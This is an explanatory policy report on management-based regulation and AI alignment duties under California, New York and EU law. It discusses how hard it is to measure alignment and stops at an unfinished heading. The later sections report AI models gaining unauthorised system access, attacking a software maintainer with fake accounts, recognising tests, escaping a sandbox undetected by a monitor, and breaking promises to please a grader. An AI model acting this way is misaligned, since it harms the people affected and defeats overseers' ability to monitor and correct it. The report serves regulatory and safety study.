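# Management-Based Regulation and AI Alignment Duties

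## Three kinds of safety rule and where alignment duties fit

Management-based regulation is a form of safety law that requires a firm to analyse the risks it creates, write a plan for dealing with them and, usually, carry the plan out. The firm chooses the means. The legal obligation is a planning duty, whether it covers writing the plan, carrying it out, or both. Governments have used this approach for meat plants, chemical works, mines and railways, and regulators in these fields seem to have arrived at it independently. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named it in *Management-Based Regulation* and worked out when it should do better than the alternatives.

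Lawmakers now face the same choice among kinds of rule for artificial intelligence. They must decide what to require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so that those models do what people intend.

### Alignment and alignment duties

An AI system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match the intentions of those it should serve. An alignment duty is a legal obligation on a developer to find, reduce or prevent misaligned behaviour in its systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had intended. CSIS's *Substantive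 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many of the more alarming cases come from experiments in which researchers deliberately staged a conflict. Other cases happened in ordinary use, such as in July 2025, when an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer instead of only answering questions) deleted a software company's entire codebase.

Anyone drafting an alignment duty has to decide whose intentions count and what exactly the AI system should match. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses Gabriel's 2020 distinction between five possibilities: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict. For example, an agent that wipes a database because its user typed the wrong folder name has followed the user's instruction but defeated their intention. When it comes to values, people disagree with each other about what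 they want from AI at all, and no wording of the duty will remove that disagreement.

The definition also covers both aims and conduct, but only conduct is easy to observe. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. They write that much research therefore uses a narrower definition in practice, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A statute would probably have to do the same, since it is much easier to give a court evidence of what a model did than of what its goals were.

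### One duty in three forms

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model in which a firm plans, then acts, then produces outputs. The outputs include the goods it sells and its effects on other people, such as pollution or injury. These effects are the outcomes that a regulator ultimately wants to change. The law can intervene at any of the three stages. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. A technology standard intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing a technique, a design or an action. A performance standard intervenes at the output stage by setting an outcome to reach or avoid and letting the firm choose the means.

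Suppose a legislature worries about AI agents that do things their users have forbidden. As a technology standard, its alignment duty might read:

> A developer shall run a second model alongside every agent it deploys. The second model shall read each action before the agent takes it and block any action the user has forbidden.

As a performance standard:

> A developer shall not deploy an agent that takes a forbidden action in more than one of every 10,000 tasks.

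As management-based regulation:

> A developer shall identify the ways its agents could come to take forbidden actions, estimate the likelihood and harm of each, choose measures against them, record all this in a plan, carry out the plan, and revise it every year and whenever it trains a new model.

An inspector can check the technology standard quickly, because the second model is either running or not. But a developer whose agent has learned to evade the monitor still complies, and a developer with a better idea than monitoring gets no credit for it. The performance standard targets the outcome people care about, but it doesn't specify which 10,000 tasks to count. Any actual count would come from a test, and the test score would be a proxy for an outcome nobody can measure directly. The management-based rule avoids both problems, but compliance then depends on the quality of the developer's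 analysis, and a regulator has to be able to tell a good analysis from a poor one. Without the words "carry out the plan", the duty would require the developer only to write a plan.

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, by a committee of the US National Academies, adds a fourth option. It sorts rules by whether they require means or ends and whether they target one cause of a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). A rule that only makes a developer pay for the harm its agents do is macro-ends regulation. Management-based regulation is macro-means regulation. Other writers call it, or close variants of it, enforced self-regulation, mandated self-regulation or meta-regulation. The committee rejects the common view that such rules are permissive. They let a firm choose its safety measures, but they prescribe how it must manage itself and do not let it replace the planning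 with another activity.

Rules that only require firms to publish information are a borderline case. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers notice and change what their firm does. If its purpose is to inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal, and the regulator still has to choose an instrument to achieve it.

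### A planning duty in practice: HACCP

US meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is of little use against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a planning duty called HACCP, for Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point. The current regulation is in eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996).

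The plant begins with a hazard analysis. It draws a flow chart of its process, identifies who will eat the product, and works out which hazards, such as salmonella on raw chicken, are reasonably likely to occur before, during and after the food's entry into the plant. A hazard counts if a prudent firm would control it, either because it has happened before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will happen with this type of product.

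Next the plant lists its critical control points, the steps at which a control can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or cut it to an acceptable level. Each point gets a critical limit, a maximum or minimum value. For the oven, which is one such point, this might be the lowest acceptable temperature at the centre of the meat. The plant chooses the number, but if the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the department's inspection arm, has set a performance standard for the product, the plant must design its limits to meet it.

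The plan must then state how workers will monitor each point and how often. It must also assign responsibility in advance for corrective action if a batch comes out too cool. The plant must find and remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and keep any harmful product off the market. If an unforeseen problem arises, the rule requires the plant to hold the affected food, review whether it may be released, and have a trained person reassess whether the new hazard belongs in the plan.

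The plant keeps records at every step. Workers enter the actual times and temperatures as they take them, with a date and a signature or initials. Before a shipment leaves, the plant reviews the entries, where practicable using someone who did not make them. It must also test at the outset that the plan works and keep verifying it, for example by calibrating the instruments. It must reassess the plan at least once a year and after any change that could affect the hazard analysis, such as new raw materials, methods or personnel.

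No regulator has to approve a HACCP plan before production starts. FSIS may afterwards read the plan and the records, watch the work and take samples. The plant must both write the plan and carry it out, so FSIS can find a system inadequate because staff are not performing the planned tasks or because the plant shipped adulterated food, even if the paperwork is in order. Small firms can learn from model plans, but FSIS's *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021) warns against using them unchanged.

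A frontier developer could copy nearly all of these steps. The hardest to copy would be the critical limit. Food scientists know which temperatures kill salmonella, and a developer would need a number whose relation to how its model will behave in use is as well understood.

Chemical plants in the United States have been subject to two similar rules since the 1990s. Both were a response to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. To protect workers, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires firms to analyse the hazards of each process that uses dangerous chemicals, write operating procedures, certify the procedures annually and audit compliance every three years. To protect neighbours, section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act requires facilities to inventory their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents,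 and write and implement a prevention plan (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*).

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires large users of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their facilities, plan how to use less, have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, and report to the state. It does not require them to carry out the plan, which stays confidential. Industry negotiated the law with an activist group to avoid outright bans.

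### When each instrument fits

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of regulatory instrument would not matter if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. A government could write an infinitely detailed technology standard and update it with every invention, or put an exact price on every harm. In practice, governments have to pay for this work. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out more cheaply than the state how to reduce the harm it does, but the firm has little reason to spend money finding out or to share what it knows. The question is therefore when a regulator can put the firm's knowledge to public use.

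They answer with a two-by-two grid. One axis is the government's cost of assessing outcomes. Regulators can assess an outcome through a proxy that correlates well with it, as when they calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs instead of putting a detector on the chimney. The other axis is how alike the regulated firms are. A sector counts as homogeneous only if most firms operate similarly at a given moment and their technology stays fairly stable over time, so a dozen identical companies that all change their methods every year would not qualify.

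Where outcomes are easy to assess and firms are alike, both a performance standard and a technology standard can work, but the performance standard will usually cost less because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. Where outcomes are easy to assess but firms differ, the performance standard is clearly better. Where outcomes are hard to assess but firms are alike and stable, the regulator can identify a good technique once and prescribe it to everyone. Where outcomes are hard to assess and firms differ or keep changing, management-based regulation is in theory the best choice, because a performance standard is impractical and a technology standard will work badly at many sites.

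Coglianese and Lazer offer the grid as general considerations that hold "all other things being equal", and they allow that good management might work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry. Beyond the grid's two scales, they add that the government needs a general understanding of its objective, even if it cannot measure progress towards it, because otherwise it has no criteria for judging a plan. The benefits of management-based regulation will not be realised until the regulator finds a way to make firms take the public goal seriously, since firms left to themselves will probably not carry out plans that cost them money.

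### Where alignment falls on the grid

Coglianese has since placed AI in the management-based category. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI tools differ too much in design, training and use, and change too fast, for uniform design standards or performance tests. Harmful outputs can also be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make exceptions for cases where a fixed rule would work. An AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a regulator could require chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with the details of a crisis line. Such rules can be part of a broader planning duty, much as the FSIS performance standards are part of HACCP.

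Their argument applies only partly to alignment duties. Much of the variety they describe is between products as different as self-driving cars, social media feeds and hiring software, while a duty on frontier developers would cover a small number of companies that make broadly the same kind of product. Those companies may be fairly similar, in which case the argument for a planning duty would depend more on how quickly their methods change and how hard it is to assess whether a model is aligned.

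Alignment also raises a problem for the theory that food and chemicals do not, because an AI system can have objectives that differ from its developer's. The 2003 framework concerns the gap between what a firm wants and what the public needs. Coglianese and Crum distinguish three cases that can arise with AI: a firm may have harmful goals that its tool serves, the firm and the regulator may agree while the tool's objective differs from theirs, or the tool's objective may match neither the firm's nor the regulator's. A planning duty suits the cases in which the tool is the problem, because the developer already has some reason to look for the fault and the law pushes it to look harder. The duty does much less about a developer whose model does exactly what the developer wants at the public's expense. If the statute defines alignment by the developer's intentions alone, that model counts as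 aligned and the developer has nothing to put in its plan.

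## What current laws require developers to do about alignment

California, New York and the European Union have each put planning duties on frontier developers. Lawmakers were mainly worried about catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The laws cover misalignment as one possible cause of a catastrophe.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies most of California's wording. The European duties are in the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the central provision, which is only a few paragraphs long. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose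 AI Models*. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with Article 55.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must plan | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
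| What they must plan | A framework on ten topics for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Article 55: assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. Code: a framework with risk tiers, acceptance criteria and mitigations |
| Must they follow the plan? | Yes | Yes | Code signatories commit to it; Article 55 requires the mitigation itself |
| Who sees the plan | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary where necessary |
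| What they must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use, normally every three months | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; a report on each model by the time of release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
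| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The operations in the first row are the arithmetic steps of training, and their number roughly measures how much computing went into a model. California and New York count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause names only the large developers. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a company above that threshold can argue to the European Commission that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk.

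The laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. To reach that sum under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue under the act's penalty clause, would have to prove 600 separate violations. The act does not define what counts as one violation.

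### The words that reach alignment

Under SB 53 a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and the incident involves a model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is mainly a problem of misuse. The other two can arise from misalignment. One is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The other is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

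An AI agent's deletion of a company's live database in July 2025 would fall outside this definition unless the loss reached a billion dollars. The Code sets a much lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report serious harm to property within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, so they might have to report a similar deletion. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of secure storage.

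SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Under the fourth, a developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. New York's law has the same clause, which is the closest either state comes to a rule about misaligned behaviour itself.

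A developer must report a model's deception only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". When a model lies during ordinary work, the developer is the first to judge whether the lie was serious enough to report. California gives the developer 15 days to report after it discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying that conclusion. Neither state's rule covers a model that deceives the public as its developer intends.

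*Recital 110*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty itself. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to consider a list of propensities, or tendencies in a model's behaviour, as possible sources of systemic risk. The list has separate entries for "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values", so the Code can cover a model that obeys its developer but disregards fundamental rights. Other entries include harmful resistance to having its goals changed, seeking power, and colluding with other AI systems.

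The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, which it defines as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### Managing misalignment without a duty to achieve alignment

No provision in these texts requires a developer to produce an aligned model. The Code has the most detailed process, but a company can complete it and still lawfully release a model it knows is misaligned in some respects.

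Before releasing a new agent, a signatory to the Code must write scenarios in which humans could lose control of the agent, then test it with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The tests must include open-ended exploration, to find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Testers must also minimise the risk that the agent deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of numbers.

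Next the company compares the results with the risk tiers set in its own framework, leaving a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. If it judges the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, from restricting the model to withdrawing it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. An agent known to ignore instructions could pass if the company showed that the agent was too weak to do severe harm, or that monitoring would reliably stop it.

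Both the Code and SB 53 start from what a model can do. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though companies may also include propensities. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they apply safeguards based on the results of their assessments. Two equally capable models could therefore fall into the same tier even if one is reliable and the other tends to deceive its overseers. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a weak model can't do catastrophic damage whatever its aims. But it means evidence about alignment mostly matters later, when the developer estimates the risk or argues that its safeguards are enough.

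The nearest thing to an alignment standard is in the Model Report, which a signatory must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). The AI Office could compare the model's behaviour with this specification, but the company writes the specification, and failing to meet it is not in itself a breach of the Code.

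SB 53 demands less, requiring a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance. The tenth topic, which matters most for alignment, is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The duty can thus apply to a model the developer has never released. The act sets no minimum quality for the safeguards a developer describes. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics, which gives the state somewhat stronger grounds to object to a vague description.

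The California legislature seems to have known how limited its act was. It wrote in its findings that the act was meant to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". Neither California's act nor New York's makes that care a general legal duty.

### What kind of rule each provision is

The framework duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are management-based. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and departing from it is a violation with its own penalty. These duties go further than the Massachusetts toxics law, which requires only a plan. The developer must also review its framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

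Most of the Code is management-based too. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Signing is optional, and the chairs call the Code "a voluntary tool" in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside it. A company that declines to sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has met its obligations under the Act.

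Article 55 mixes all three kinds of rule. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is management-based, although the article does not mention a written plan. The duty to test models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art resembles a technology standard. The duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" is closer to a performance standard, since it sets an outcome and leaves the method open. However, it would be hard to enforce as one without a numerical threshold.

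The Code's rule on whether to proceed with a model is also mixed. A signatory may continue only if the risk is acceptable, which resembles a performance standard, but the firm itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Meat plants also set their own limits under HACCP, but food inspectors can use a performance standard to constrain those limits. The Code sets no external numerical limit for loss of control.

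Some of the Code's security measures are technology standards, but a company can replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective. These standards include multi-factor authentication, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. The Code counts AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company, alongside disgruntled employees and spies, so the sandbox rule is a rare case of a prescribed technique against misaligned behaviour. A company is exempt from all the security requirements for any model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

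Incident-reporting requirements resemble technology standards in that they prescribe an action with a deadline. A regulator can easily tell whether a report arrived on time, but will find it much harder to tell whether a company has reported everything it should have.

Both states ban a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. The ban is most like a performance standard because it forbids a result without prescribing a method, but the result concerns what the company says, not what its model does. Its main effect is probably to support the planning duty, because once a company has published its framework, a prosecutor can check any claim that the company is following it. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that relied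 on a respected but flawed alignment test would probably not be liable for reporting the result.

California also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response. These are again prescribed actions, and they could make the planning duty easier to enforce, since staff are well placed to notice when a developer departs from its plan. New York's final act has no such protection, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included it.

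Both states also dropped stricter fixed requirements. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and, for certain AI, a "kill switch", which is a technology standard. MultiState reports that New York also removed third-party audits. The enacted laws are therefore closer to pure management-based regulation than the earlier proposals were.

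None of the three laws requires preapproval. New York comes closest in form, because a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. But the statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and the developer does not need the state to accept a safety plan first. Large developers must also share the cost of the office that administers the law.

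### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year from January 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions, including the computing threshold.

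New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text and changed the start date. It also lets the new office within the Department of Financial Services write further rules, which could require developers to send their frameworks to the office directly.

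The EU duties have applied to model providers since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no delay for providers of general-purpose models and reports that the AI Office gained supervisory powers. While the law was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the postponement would not directly affect enforcement against model providers.

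The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, writes that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. It prefers to begin with technical discussions about compliance. If these fail, it can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also test models itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may receive the same access as a company's own employees, including to the model's weights, and the Commission may make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a release while it investigates if there is a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, there appears to be a breach of the Act.

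The Commission has used some of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information, on security and copyright, to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

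In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether federal law will override state law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill targets state laws related to AI development, which would probably include the framework duties in both states.

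The dispute was still going in late November. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. EPIC held that the White House could not remove SB 53 by itself. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

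## Step one: judge whether alignment can be measured

If a government could cheaply measure how well aligned a model is, it could set a maximum failure rate and would have little need for a planning duty. A proxy that correlates well with alignment would be enough. The cost of measurement is one of the two scales on Coglianese and Lazer's grid, and a drafter should assess it first.

For alignment, the outcome a regulator would want to know is how often a model goes against people's intentions across everything they use it for. Nobody can observe this frequency directly, because someone would have to read every run and work out what the person wanted. The regulator has to estimate it, usually from tests.

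### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a developer gives an agent n test tasks and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out is the upper bound on p, and it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

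Here is what that means for an agent that people run a million times a day:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the trials cannot show that. A developer can easily afford 30,000 trials if each is a short conversation. Long agent tasks cost more to run and much more to check. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a developer that had to prove a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

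Testing of this kind cannot realistically rule out catastrophes. If a legislature wanted 95% confidence that the same agent had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the developer would need about 110 billion clean trials, or 300 years of use. Developers rate such risks in words instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's most capable models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments. The company explained that it had become less certain after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

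The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Anthropic has searched for failures on a much larger scale. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during what they had been told were simulations, because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked. It then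 scanned 481 million transcripts automatically, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

So a developer can search an enormous number of runs for one kind of failure, but it is harder to turn the result into a failure rate. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts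 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The three estimates come from different models and set-ups, so they don't measure the same quantity. But the choice of tasks can change a failure rate by a factor of millions, so any rule that contains one has to specify which tasks count. The tasks also have to vary, because running one scenario 3,000 times reveals very little about other scenarios.

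### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in tests. Food inspectors can make the equivalent assumption because bacteria do not react to being tested. But in 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warned that it had become more common for models to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

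In some tests, models now almost always recognise or suspect that they are being evaluated, which is called test awareness. AISI's latest evidence was published on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

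A model that wonders whether it is being tested might still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic investigated whether test awareness changes behavior, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection seems right, because without that information a regulator can't even roughly correct a test score for test awareness.

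A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. AISI staff reran, in simulation, the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation. If this is right, a bad test result is more useful to a regulator than a good one, since tests can expose some misaligned models but can't certify that a model is aligned.

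A regulator could try to avoid the problem by counting failures in real use. This requires monitoring agents as they work, typically with a second AI model that reads their actions, their written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as a core method of oversight, but its experiments show that some models can get past a monitor. The researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six.

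AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It measured what the model could do on request, which may be very different from what the model would do unprompted. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring works better when the monitor reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. But models depend on written reasoning less than they used to. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents write much less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

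AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. But as a measure of alignment, monitoring gives only a lower bound on failures, and the number it misses probably changes with each new model.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model trained this way could learn either to do what its developer wants or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically and get the same test scores.

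*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

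A version from late in training broke its promise in 87% of runs if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards completion, and in 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The same gap appeared on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. So a regulator who tested the late version while it believed that the grader rewards honesty would see it usually keep its promise, even though it would usually break that promise if it came to believe that the grader rewards completion.

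OpenAI's released models get safety training that these versions did not, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a released model would lie. Most of the tests also involved coding, so the pattern may be weaker or stronger in other kinds of work. When the researchers measured the same tendency with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, it clearly grew during training on two of their four main sets of tasks, but the evidence from the other two was mixed. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one particular party, and it usually identified the right one. The result is good evidence that capability training can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will score well.

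### When developers train on the test

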